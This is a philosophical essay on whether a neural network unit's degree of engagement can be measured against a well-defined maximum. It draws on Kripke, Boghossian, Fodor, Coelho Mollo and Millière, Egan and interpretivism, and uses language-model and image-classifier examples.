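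Boghossian replies that we still need to know which rule this part of the brain follows. It too will break down eventually, so its own behaviour fits both plus and some version of quus. He uses an example from Edward Stabler, in which a wire receives electrical pulses at one end and passes them on at the other. If we take the number of pulses as a number, the wire seems to compute the function that returns every number unchanged. But suppose that it stops conducting after 57 pulses. It has then behaved exactly as a device should if it computes

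Bent(x) = x if x < 58, and 0 otherwise.

Stabler answered that the wire would have kept passing pulses if it had continued to work normally. That is true if working normally means being a conductor. If it means conducting 57 pulses and then stopping, the wire computed Bent and worked perfectly. We can't tell which standard applies by looking at the wire. For artefacts, we usually appeal to what the designer intended.

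A computer counter that stores whole numbers in 16 bits can go up to 65,535, and adding 1 to that returns it to 0. We can say that the counter adds but fails at the top of its range, or that it correctly computes a function that starts again at 0. Programmers sometimes rely on the return to 0, so for them it isn't a failure. The designers' intentions settle which description is right for the counter, but nobody decided in advance what most of the features inside a trained network should do, so we can't use a designer's intentions to tell when one of them is malfunctioning.

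Another possible answer is that the simpler function is the right one. David Lewis thought that adding is a more natural way to continue than quadding, which requires an extra "or", and that this makes plus the better candidate for what someone means. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both properties of objects and mathematical functions. If one did, Lewis's reply would be strong, because it relies on a fact about the functions themselves and doesn't require the woman to have any dispositions beyond those she actually has.

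### Irreducible or indeterminate

Kripke's sceptic concluded that no one ever means anything by a word, which Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable". In 1989 Boghossian used related arguments to support the view that meaning is real but can't be reduced to facts that don't already involve meaning. In 2015 he concluded only that if non-intentional facts (facts that don't involve content) are all that determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. Content is therefore either irreducible or indeterminate, but the argument doesn't establish which.

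The weaker conclusion excludes more theories than it might seem to. A philosopher can give up on defining meaning in physical terms and still hold that meaning supervenes on dispositions, so that two people can't differ in what they mean unless they also differ in their dispositions. Some of Boghossian's arguments don't affect this view, such as his argument that no single set of ideal conditions could be part of what it is to mean addition, because there might be creatures who add best in a noisy room after a sleepless night. Supervenience allows different conditions for different creatures, and so could an engagement measure, which would need a separate scale for each kind of system anyway.

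The argument from inaccessible numbers also applies to the claim that meaning supervenes on dispositions. Someone who means plus and someone who means quus would have the same dispositions if the functions differ only for numbers neither person can reach. Anyone who insists that these dispositions determine plus has to say that no one could mean quus by a basic symbol. Boghossian finds it hard to see why plus should be so privileged when the dispositions fit both functions.

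The argument succeeds if three premises are true: that the relevant dispositions are the ones a system has with its present powers, that those dispositions don't distinguish plus from every version of quus, and that no other non-intentional fact does either. The first is plausible, although the example of the language model with an adjustable limit shows that "present powers" is vague. The second is hard to deny. The argument depends most on the third, which Lewis would reject.

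It is also less clear how far the argument extends beyond arithmetic. Boghossian points out that "dog" has to apply to every possible dog and to nothing else, so its content covers infinitely many cases too. But he leaves open whether the indeterminacy arises for such words. For a horse unit in a network, the most pressing question is usually whether its content includes cows seen at dusk, and the network can easily process those inputs.

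### Magpies, currawongs and background beliefs

Boghossian had earlier given a separate argument against ideal conditions that doesn't depend on large numbers. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything can cause almost any belief. For example, someone who sees a currawong, an Australian bird that can be mistaken for a magpie, might think "there's a magpie" because he believes that magpies look like that, because he believes that the only birds nearby are magpies, or because he trusts the Pope and the Pope has said that this bird is a magpie. Ideal conditions for *magpie* would have to exclude every set of beliefs that could lead someone to take another bird for a magpie.

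In a two-part 2003 paper by Weir and Miller, Alexander Miller distinguishes three objections in this argument and calls them circularity, open-endedness and certification. He argues that all three fail and concludes that we have to judge theories of ideal conditions one at a time.

According to the circularity objection, we can't exclude a belief from the ideal conditions unless we can say, in non-intentional terms, what it is to have that belief. An account of this would already be a theory of content, so we wouldn't need the ideal conditions. But we may not have to identify beliefs in order to exclude them, because some physical condition might keep out all background beliefs at once. It is fair to ask a dispositionalist to name such a condition, but the objection doesn't show that none exists.

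The open-endedness objection is that the list of interfering beliefs never ends, so no one could finish stating the conditions. This is the weakest of the three objections, because a short description can exclude infinitely many things without listing them, as "no number above 10" does. Boghossian could reply that interfering beliefs have nothing in common that we could describe without mentioning their content. That may be true, but the open-endedness objection would then depend on the circularity objection.

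According to the certification objection, we could never show that a condition C is ideal, even if it is. We would have to check that C excludes every interfering belief, which would require necessary conditions for having each belief, and the theory gives only sufficient ones. Even if it gave both, the list of beliefs to check would be endless. If this is right, it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to measure something. But a theory can be true even if nobody can verify it this way, and scientists accept claims about ideal gases without coming close to checking every case.

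Podlaskowski answers the circularity and infinity objections by denying that a single disposition fixes a content. On his account, the content of the magpie symbol depends on a network of dispositions to use it, for example in perception and in inference. Someone who finds magpie droppings and infers that there are magpies about exercises one of these dispositions. Podlaskowski counts such indirect routes to the thought as part of what gives the symbol its content, whereas Boghossian treats them as interference that a theory has to exclude. Podlaskowski also explains the relations between beliefs by the relations between the dispositions that underlie them.

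This makes sense of inferences like the one from droppings to magpies, but it is less helpful when trusting the Pope leads someone from a currawong to the thought of a magpie. We don't want that disposition to help determine what "magpie" means. Podlaskowski excludes mistaken uses by counting only dispositions that operate under appropriate conditions. His account shows that a theory of dispositions can accept that beliefs depend on one another, but he takes no position on what the appropriate conditions are, so we still need a way to say when a disposition is an error.

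The argument from background beliefs also assumes that such beliefs can affect which states an input activates, which isn't true of some AI systems. An ordinary image classifier computes each unit's activation from the pixels alone, so background beliefs can't interfere. It might still be hard to find conditions that exclude error, but not for Boghossian's reason. A language model is closer to his case because a prompt can supply almost any background assumption. If a user writes that all currawongs are called magpies in this story, a mention of a currawong may well activate the model's states for magpies.

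### Present dispositions or past causes

A last argument concerns things that a system could never tell apart. Boghossian imagines a substance, ABC, whose chemistry differs from water's in a way detectable only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where no human could survive long enough to measure anything. In any conditions we could reach, ABC would cause us to think "water" just as H₂O does. If "water" means whatever would cause that thought under ideal conditions, it means *H₂O or ABC*. Yet "water" seems to name the kind of stuff that most of our local samples are made of, and ABC is a different kind.

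Fodor responded by adding the condition that a symbol means X only if Xs have actually caused it at some time. If all the ABC is on Pluto, it has never caused anyone to think "water", so it isn't part of the content. Boghossian objects that people can think about unicorns although no unicorn has ever caused a thought, so on Fodor's revised theory *unicorn* can't be a basic concept and people must have built it from others. He also objects that the condition fails if our lakes contain traces of ABC, because ABC would then have caused some thoughts of water. The theory would have to include ABC in the meaning of "water", although we would regard it as an impurity, like the iron pyrites that people sometimes take for gold.

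The argument about ABC depends on the premise that a system can represent one thing and not another even if it could never distinguish them. This is plausible for people who use "water" as the name of a chemical kind, but less so for a network feature, which might represent anything that looks like water.

Theories that define content by present dispositions face a dilemma. Without history, they can't separate contents that the system couldn't tell apart under any conditions it could reach, but if they include history, present dispositions no longer fix content by themselves. For example, two networks could have exactly the same weights even though one was trained on photographs of horses and the other on photographs of model horses so lifelike that the two sets of pictures are identical. The networks would respond identically to every possible input, under ideal conditions or any others.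 If history is left out, their states have the same content, and neither network represents horses as opposed to models. If history is included, one may represent horses and the other models, but no comparison of their activations would reveal the difference.

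## The objection that an indeterminate limit leaves the measure empty

If no fact settles which conditions are ideal for a state, no fact settles how active the state would be under them. A measure that compares actual activity with this ideal would then have no top to its scale. In steps, the objection is:

1. A state's degree of engagement is its actual activity divided by a limit.
2. If no fact settles the limit, no fact settles the result of the division.
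3. No fact settles the limit.
4. So no fact settles any state's degree of engagement.
5. If no fact settles what a measure should read, we learn nothing from its readings.
6. So we learn nothing from an engagement measure.

This argument is a reconstruction, and the closest published argument is about probability. In *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, Hájek attacks the view that an outcome's probability is the limit its share of trials would approach in an infinite sequence. On that view, a coin tossed ten times and then melted down had a probability of ½ of landing heads if the share of heads would have approached ½ in endless tosses. One of Hájek's arguments is that reordering the same trials can change the limit. The engagement measure also relies on an ideal case that never occurs, but only for its denominator. Without a limit, a frequentist has no probability at all,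 but someone who measures engagement still has the activation and may be able to use it.

Step 2 is hard to deny except for a state with an activation of zero, which scores 0 whether its limit is 10 or 40. The objection therefore depends on whether the limit is indeterminate and on whether we need exact scores to learn anything.

### How a limit can fail

A limit may not exist, as when nothing bounds a ReLU's activation. A share can also fail to settle even though it stays within bounds. Suppose a language model has a feature that is active whenever its users write in French. They write in French for one day, in English for the next two, in French for four, in English for eight, and so on, with each stretch twice as long as the last. At the end of every English stretch, the feature has been active on exactly a third of the days. At the end of the later French stretches, it has been active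 on about two thirds. The share keeps moving between these values, so the feature has no long-run share of active days.

In other cases the limit exists but depends on the order in which we count. If we list the whole numbers in their usual order, the share that are even approaches a half. If we instead list two odd numbers, then one even number, and so on (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ...), every whole number still appears exactly once, but the share that are even approaches a third. If we put no bound on the length of a text, the possible texts also form an endless list, and the share of them that activate a feature can depend on how we order them. Anyone who bases the measure on a particular order, even the natural-seeming one from short texts to long, has to say why it is the right one.

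Idealising in two respects at once can have the same effect. Suppose a probe's accuracy is n/(n + m), where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of parameters. The accuracy approaches 1 as n grows with m fixed, and 0 as m grows with n fixed. A probe with unlimited examples and unlimited parameters therefore has no definite accuracy until we specify how fast n grows relative to m.

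A limit can also be a convention. A teacher can mark an essay out of 20 or out of 100. One maximum may be more convenient than the other, but neither is true or false. Kröger's reference value of 1 for activation in his speech model was a choice of this kind. People who agree on a convention will all calculate the same figure, so the measure can still be usable.

Or the limit may be a definite number that nobody knows. An image classifier that accepts pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colours per pixel and 256 levels of each, has more than 10^362,000 possible inputs. That is far too many to check for the one that activates a given unit most, but we can bound the maximum. Suppose the best picture that a search has found gives an activation of 40, and a calculation from the weights shows that no picture could give more than 60. A photograph that gives 8 then has a strength between 0.13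 and 0.20, and further work could narrow this range.

There is a fact left to find only if the limit is unknown rather than indeterminate. Someone who accepts step 3 because nobody has found a unit's maximum has confused the two.

### A definite limit that is no use

Even a completely determinate limit may not give us a useful measure. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them has

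50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

possible inputs of full length. This set is finite, and we can say exactly what belongs to it, but nearly everything in it is gibberish. Suppose that at each position about 50 tokens would make a sensible continuation. There would then be about 10^1,699 sensible texts, or one in every 10^3,000 inputs.

A feature active on every sensible text and nothing else would be active on a share of 10^−3,000 of the possible inputs. A feature that responded only to random strings of tokens would score almost 1. The strength version has the same problem, because the highest activation over the whole set could easily come from a string no one would ever write. An unlimited probe was useless for a similar reason, since every reversible layer reached the limit it set.

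The network's construction can also supply a definite but unhelpful limit. Many language models rescale the list of activations before each layer reads it, so that the average of the squared entries is 1. A list of 10,000 entries then has a length of √10,000, or 100, so no direction can have an activation above 100. But a direction reaches 100 only if the whole list points that way, and the list then can't represent anything else. Every feature would therefore look faint on any real text when measured against 100.

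### Comparisons that survive

Step 5 is wrong as it stands. Even if no fact settles two scores, there may be a fact about how they compare. Suppose two units have activations of 8 and 4 and share a limit L. Then

(8/L) ÷ (4/L) = 2,

whatever L is. With a limit of 10 the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and with a limit of 40 they are 0.2 and 0.1, but the ratio between them is always 2 to 1.

A single unit's responses to two photographs always share the same limit. As long as the unit's zero is meaningful, we can say that one photograph of a dog engages it twice as much as another without deciding what its maximum is. This supports the measure only modestly, because the limit cancels and we could have reached the same conclusion from the raw activations.

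The objection has more force when we compare units that have different limits. Suppose the unit at 8 has a limit of 10 if we count only photographs and 40 if we count synthetic images, as in the earlier case of the dog photograph, and the unit at 4 has a limit of 8. The first unit then scores either 0.8 or 0.2, and the second scores 0.5, so the choice of limit determines which is more engaged.

But we don't need to know the exact limit to settle the order. The two scores are equal when the first unit's limit is 16. If we could show that its limit lies between 10 and 15, its score would lie between 0.53 and 0.8, and it would be the more engaged unit at any limit in that range. Call a limit admissible if we have no good reason to exclude it. A comparison that comes out the same on every admissible limit is meaningful, even if none of those limits is uniquely correct. Some philosophers treat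 vague words similarly. There is no exact height at which people start to be tall, but someone who measures two metres is tall wherever we could reasonably draw the line.

This also works in some cases where the limit doesn't exist. *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) extends frequentism to sequences whose frequencies never settle. It replaces the missing limit with the sequence's cluster points, the values that the frequency keeps coming arbitrarily close to. For the French feature, these are all the values from a third to two thirds. A feature whose share of active days settles at 0.8 is therefore active more often in the long run than the French feature, but we can't rank the French feature against one whose share settles at 0.5.

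This helps only if the range of admissible limits is fairly narrow. If the first unit's limit could be any number from 8 upwards, its score could be anything from 1 down to almost 0, and we could not meaningfully compare it with the second unit's score. A defender of the measure therefore needs a way to rule out some limits, even if more than one remains.

### Taking the limit from the training data

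A unit's limit could be its highest activation on the network's training data, and the information version could use the mix of inputs in that data as its reference set. Both are determinate, since every training set is finite, and both exclude most of the gibberish.

It still matters whether we count only pre-training or also post-training, when developers train the model further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Suppose a feature for doses of medicine has a maximum activation of 20 on the pre-training text and 12 on the post-training examples. An activation of 9 is 0.45 of the first maximum and 0.75 of the second. Pooling the two sets gives a maximum of 20, so the examples that taught the model how to answer patients would have no effect on the scale.

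A single strange input can also set the limit. If one garbled web page raises the feature's activation to 90, the activation of 9 falls to a strength of 0.1. Researchers could ignore the highest 0.1% of activations, but choosing 0.1% rather than 1% is a matter of convention.

A more basic drawback is that the training data include inputs the network got wrong. If a cow at night gave the horse state its highest activation in training, we would measure horses against that cow, and we could exclude it only by first deciding that the state represents horses.

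### Taking the limit from a state's function

Theories that appeal to functions do give a reason to exclude the cow. If the state has the function of indicating horses, its limit can be the highest activation it reaches on a horse.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can give a network's states such functions, even if the network gets its information about the world through text that people wrote. Like Williams, they appeal to training that rewards true answers. States that help the model give such answers persist because of what they indicate about the world. They think pre-training alone probably gives states this kind of function only in limited domains, such as the board positions in Othello-GPT. They doubt that the states of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, have such functions at all, because success at matching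 depends only on the match. If they are right, some states that researchers routinely study have no functional limit that involves the world.

The main drawback of this approach is that two networks with the same weights can have different contents, like the ones trained on real and model horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random initial weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. It would produce the same answers, but they hold that its states would represent nothing, because no process selected them for anything. In a variant called "Lucky Pre-Training", a model that has only been pre-trained happens to end up with the same weights as one that has also been post-trained. The lucky model's states have whatever content pre-training can supply, but lack the content that the other model's states owe to post-training.

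Two models could therefore have the same activation of 9 on the same prompt, but only one would have a limit to divide it by when calculating engagement. A researcher would need the training records to tell which one.

In 2024 the philosopher Grindrod objected that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure like fine-tuning decided whether a model's states had content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system's performance and the content of its states are separate matters, and that even brief fine-tuning would start to give the Swamp LLM functions. They may be right about content, but then a state could go from having no score to having one while its activations hardly changed.

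Functions don't always single out one content either. If training selected a state for its response to flies, it probably also selected it, in the same circumstances, for its response to small dark moving things. Suppose the state's activation reaches at most 10 on flies but 16 on some other small dark moving thing. An activation of 8 then scores 0.8 or 0.5, depending on how we describe the function. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard traditional worries about determinacy as misguided if a theory of content is meant to serve scientific explanation. Either description may work equally well in explaining how a frog feeds, but they still give different scores.

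We also can't assume that a network's categories match ours. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models' states may be partly or wholly alien, because the pressures that shaped them were unlike those that shaped human concepts. If so, it would be hard to list the inputs on which a state performs its function, and we need that list to find the state's highest activation on them. They also ask what has content when an AI system combines a language model with memory, tools and a planning module. It might be the model, one of the modules or the whole system, and each could have its own function and therefore its own scale.

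### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a different source of functions. An AI system has the "deployment function" of doing whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained to predict text. A component's function is then whatever it does that contributes to the whole system's function.

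The paper replies to the complaint that nobody decided what the features inside a trained network should do. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea. The paper contends that forming the plates was therefore the minerals' function. Similarly, engineers can give a feature a function without knowing anything about it, by intending the whole system to do something that the feature contributes to.

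On this account, the Swamp LLM's states would acquire functions as soon as someone put the model to use. The account also suits the many interpretability researchers who want to know how a component contributes to the tasks we use a model for today. It allows for misrepresentation, because a component that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning.

But people use the same system for different purposes. Suppose a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, and a user gets it to write ghost stories. When the model answers questions, a feature for supernatural events might help it treat doubtful claims with caution, and the feature's activation might peak at 6. When the model writes ghost stories, the feature supplies material and its activation peaks at 15. An activation of 5 scores 0.83 relative to the company's purpose and 0.33 relative to the user's. The score would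 also change if the company used the model for a new purpose, although the model's weights and its activations on any given prompt would stay the same.

A state's function, whatever its source, may not determine how much activity is enough for full engagement. If the horse state makes a classifier output "horse" whenever its activation is above 3, then it performs that function no better at 9 than at 4. If we set the limit at 3 because more activation adds nothing, a horse in daylight and a horse half hidden by a hedge would both score 1, and we would lose most of the differences of degree that we set out to measure.

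### Letting the investigator's purpose decide

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, doubts that any natural relation between a state and the world picks out a single content. For the frog's visual state, the candidates include flies, food and small dark moving things. She calls looking for the one correct answer "something of a fool's errand". Investigators choose a content that suits the ability they want to explain and their audience.

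According to Egan, the theory itself describes the mathematical function that a mechanism computes and the general facts about the environment that explain why computing it is useful. For example, one mechanism in early vision smooths an image and calculates how sharply the brightness changes from point to point. Saying that it represents the edges of objects adds what she calls an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability to see. The mechanism can misrepresent a shadow as an edge in low light, but only relative to the task of seeing objects, because it still performs the same calculation.

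She illustrates this with an imaginary planet where light behaves differently. A mechanism that tracks edges on Earth tracks shadows there, and helps the local animals see just as well. A textbook for Earth can say that the mechanism represents edges. An edition for both planets has to use a broader category, "edgedows", which includes edges and shadows, and readers on Earth find it harder to follow. Suppose one of the mechanism's states reaches a maximum of 10 on edges and 14 on shadows. If the publisher switched to the broader category to sell more books, the score for an activation of 7 would fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

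Applied to the measure, this view would make the limit depend on the question being asked. Someone who wants to know how typical a dog photograph is can divide its activation of 8 by the 10 that the best photograph gives, for a score of 0.8. Someone who wants to know how strongly an attacker could activate the unit can divide the same 8 by the 40 that a synthetic image gives, for a score of 0.2. Both scores are then correct answers to different questions.

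This is probably the most accurate description of what researchers do when they report an activation as a percentage of some maximum. But it means giving up the idea that a state has its own degree of engagement. It would also let a developer make a feature for deception look weakly engaged by choosing a high limit. Egan could object that the limit has to suit the explanation, but people who disagree about what needs explaining would still disagree about the score. Her view also leaves open the prior question of what makes a physical system eligible to have content attributed to it. Wu (2026) points out in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that we need to answer this even if attributing content is a matter of interpretation. We could choose a limit for a thermostat's bending metal strip and calculate a score, but this wouldn't show that the strip represents anything.

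### Limits within the system

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, replies to Egan that the system itself can restrict its contents. He accepts her demand that content should make a real contribution to the science and not depend on how scientists like to present their results. He argues that Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of monkeys' face cells meets this demand.

Chang and Tsao described each face with 25 numbers for its shape, such as the width of the face and the height of the eyes, and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds multiply the 50 numbers by a set of weights and add up the results. Since the operation is the same, Heemskerk concludes that the scientists distinguish the cells by what they represent. A defender of Egan could say that cells with different weights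 compute different mathematical functions. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle explains the values of the weights, which only make sense as a record of which aspects of a face the cell responds to.

As in his maxMI theory, he counts only what the system can detect and its later parts can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but every later neuron treats any rate above 50 as 50. A scientist recording the neuron could tell the colours apart, but the rest of the system could not, so the neuron doesn't carry the difference for that system.

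Heemskerk uses this example to limit content, but it also suggests 50 as the top of the scale, like the cut-off of 1 in Kröger's speech model. A scientist who took 100 as the limit because the neuron can reach it would score green at 0.5, even though nothing in the system could respond to it more strongly. The limit depends on how the system works, so the scientist can be wrong about it. In an artificial network, researchers could look for such a limit by raising an activation until later layers stopped responding to further increases.

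There may be no such ceiling, or more than one. If one later region registers rates up to 50 and another up to 80, the response to green scores 1 for the first and 0.63 for the second. Evidence about what a system can decode is also scarce. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells, but Heemskerk says further tests are needed to establish whether the monkey's brain extracts the same information. He asks only that a content be as determinate as any other testable scientific claim. If we hold a limit to the same standard, one known only to lie between 10 and 15 may be precise enough for some comparisons but not others.

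### Constraints of ideal rationality

Interpretivists would start from the best interpretation of the whole system, assuming it is more or less rational. The top of the scale could then be the confidence an ideally rational system would have in a claim, given the same evidence. A system that gave a claim a credence of 0.4 when the evidence supported 0.8 would be halfway up the scale. This scale would apply to the system's beliefs but not to a single unit's activation.

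*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, another 2026 conference paper, argues that even ideal rationality may not determine what an agent believes. The problem, which goes back to Quine and Davidson, is that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may make equally good sense of an agent's behaviour and internal organisation. Chalmers's thought log would then depend on choices the interpreter made before logging began.

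Suppose an AI agent will pay up to 20 units for a ticket in a draw. It might give the ticket a 20% chance of winning and value the prize at 100 units, or give it a 40% chance and value the prize at 50. The ticket is worth 20 units to the agent either way, so both interpretations make it perfectly rational. A log would record a credence of 0.2 under the first interpretation and 0.4 under the second.

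More evidence can rule out some interpretations. If someone offers the agent the prize for certain and it refuses to pay more than 50, the first interpretation is wrong. The agent's activations might also rule out some interpretations that fit its behaviour. But incompatible interpretations might remain however much evidence we collected, much as Kripke's sceptic could always find another version of quus.

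The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find a justification for constraints strict enough to leave only one interpretation. Strict constraints would be a poor fit for a language model whose answers change with the wording of the question, since an ideally rational system's answers wouldn't. They can also produce definite but false results. For instance, we could require that the agent value money in proportion to the amount. If the prize is $100 and the agent will pay only $20 for the ticket, its credence that the ticket will win must then be 0.2. But an agent that dislikes risk might pay only $20 for a ticket it thinks has a 40% chance of winning, and the log would record half its actual credence.
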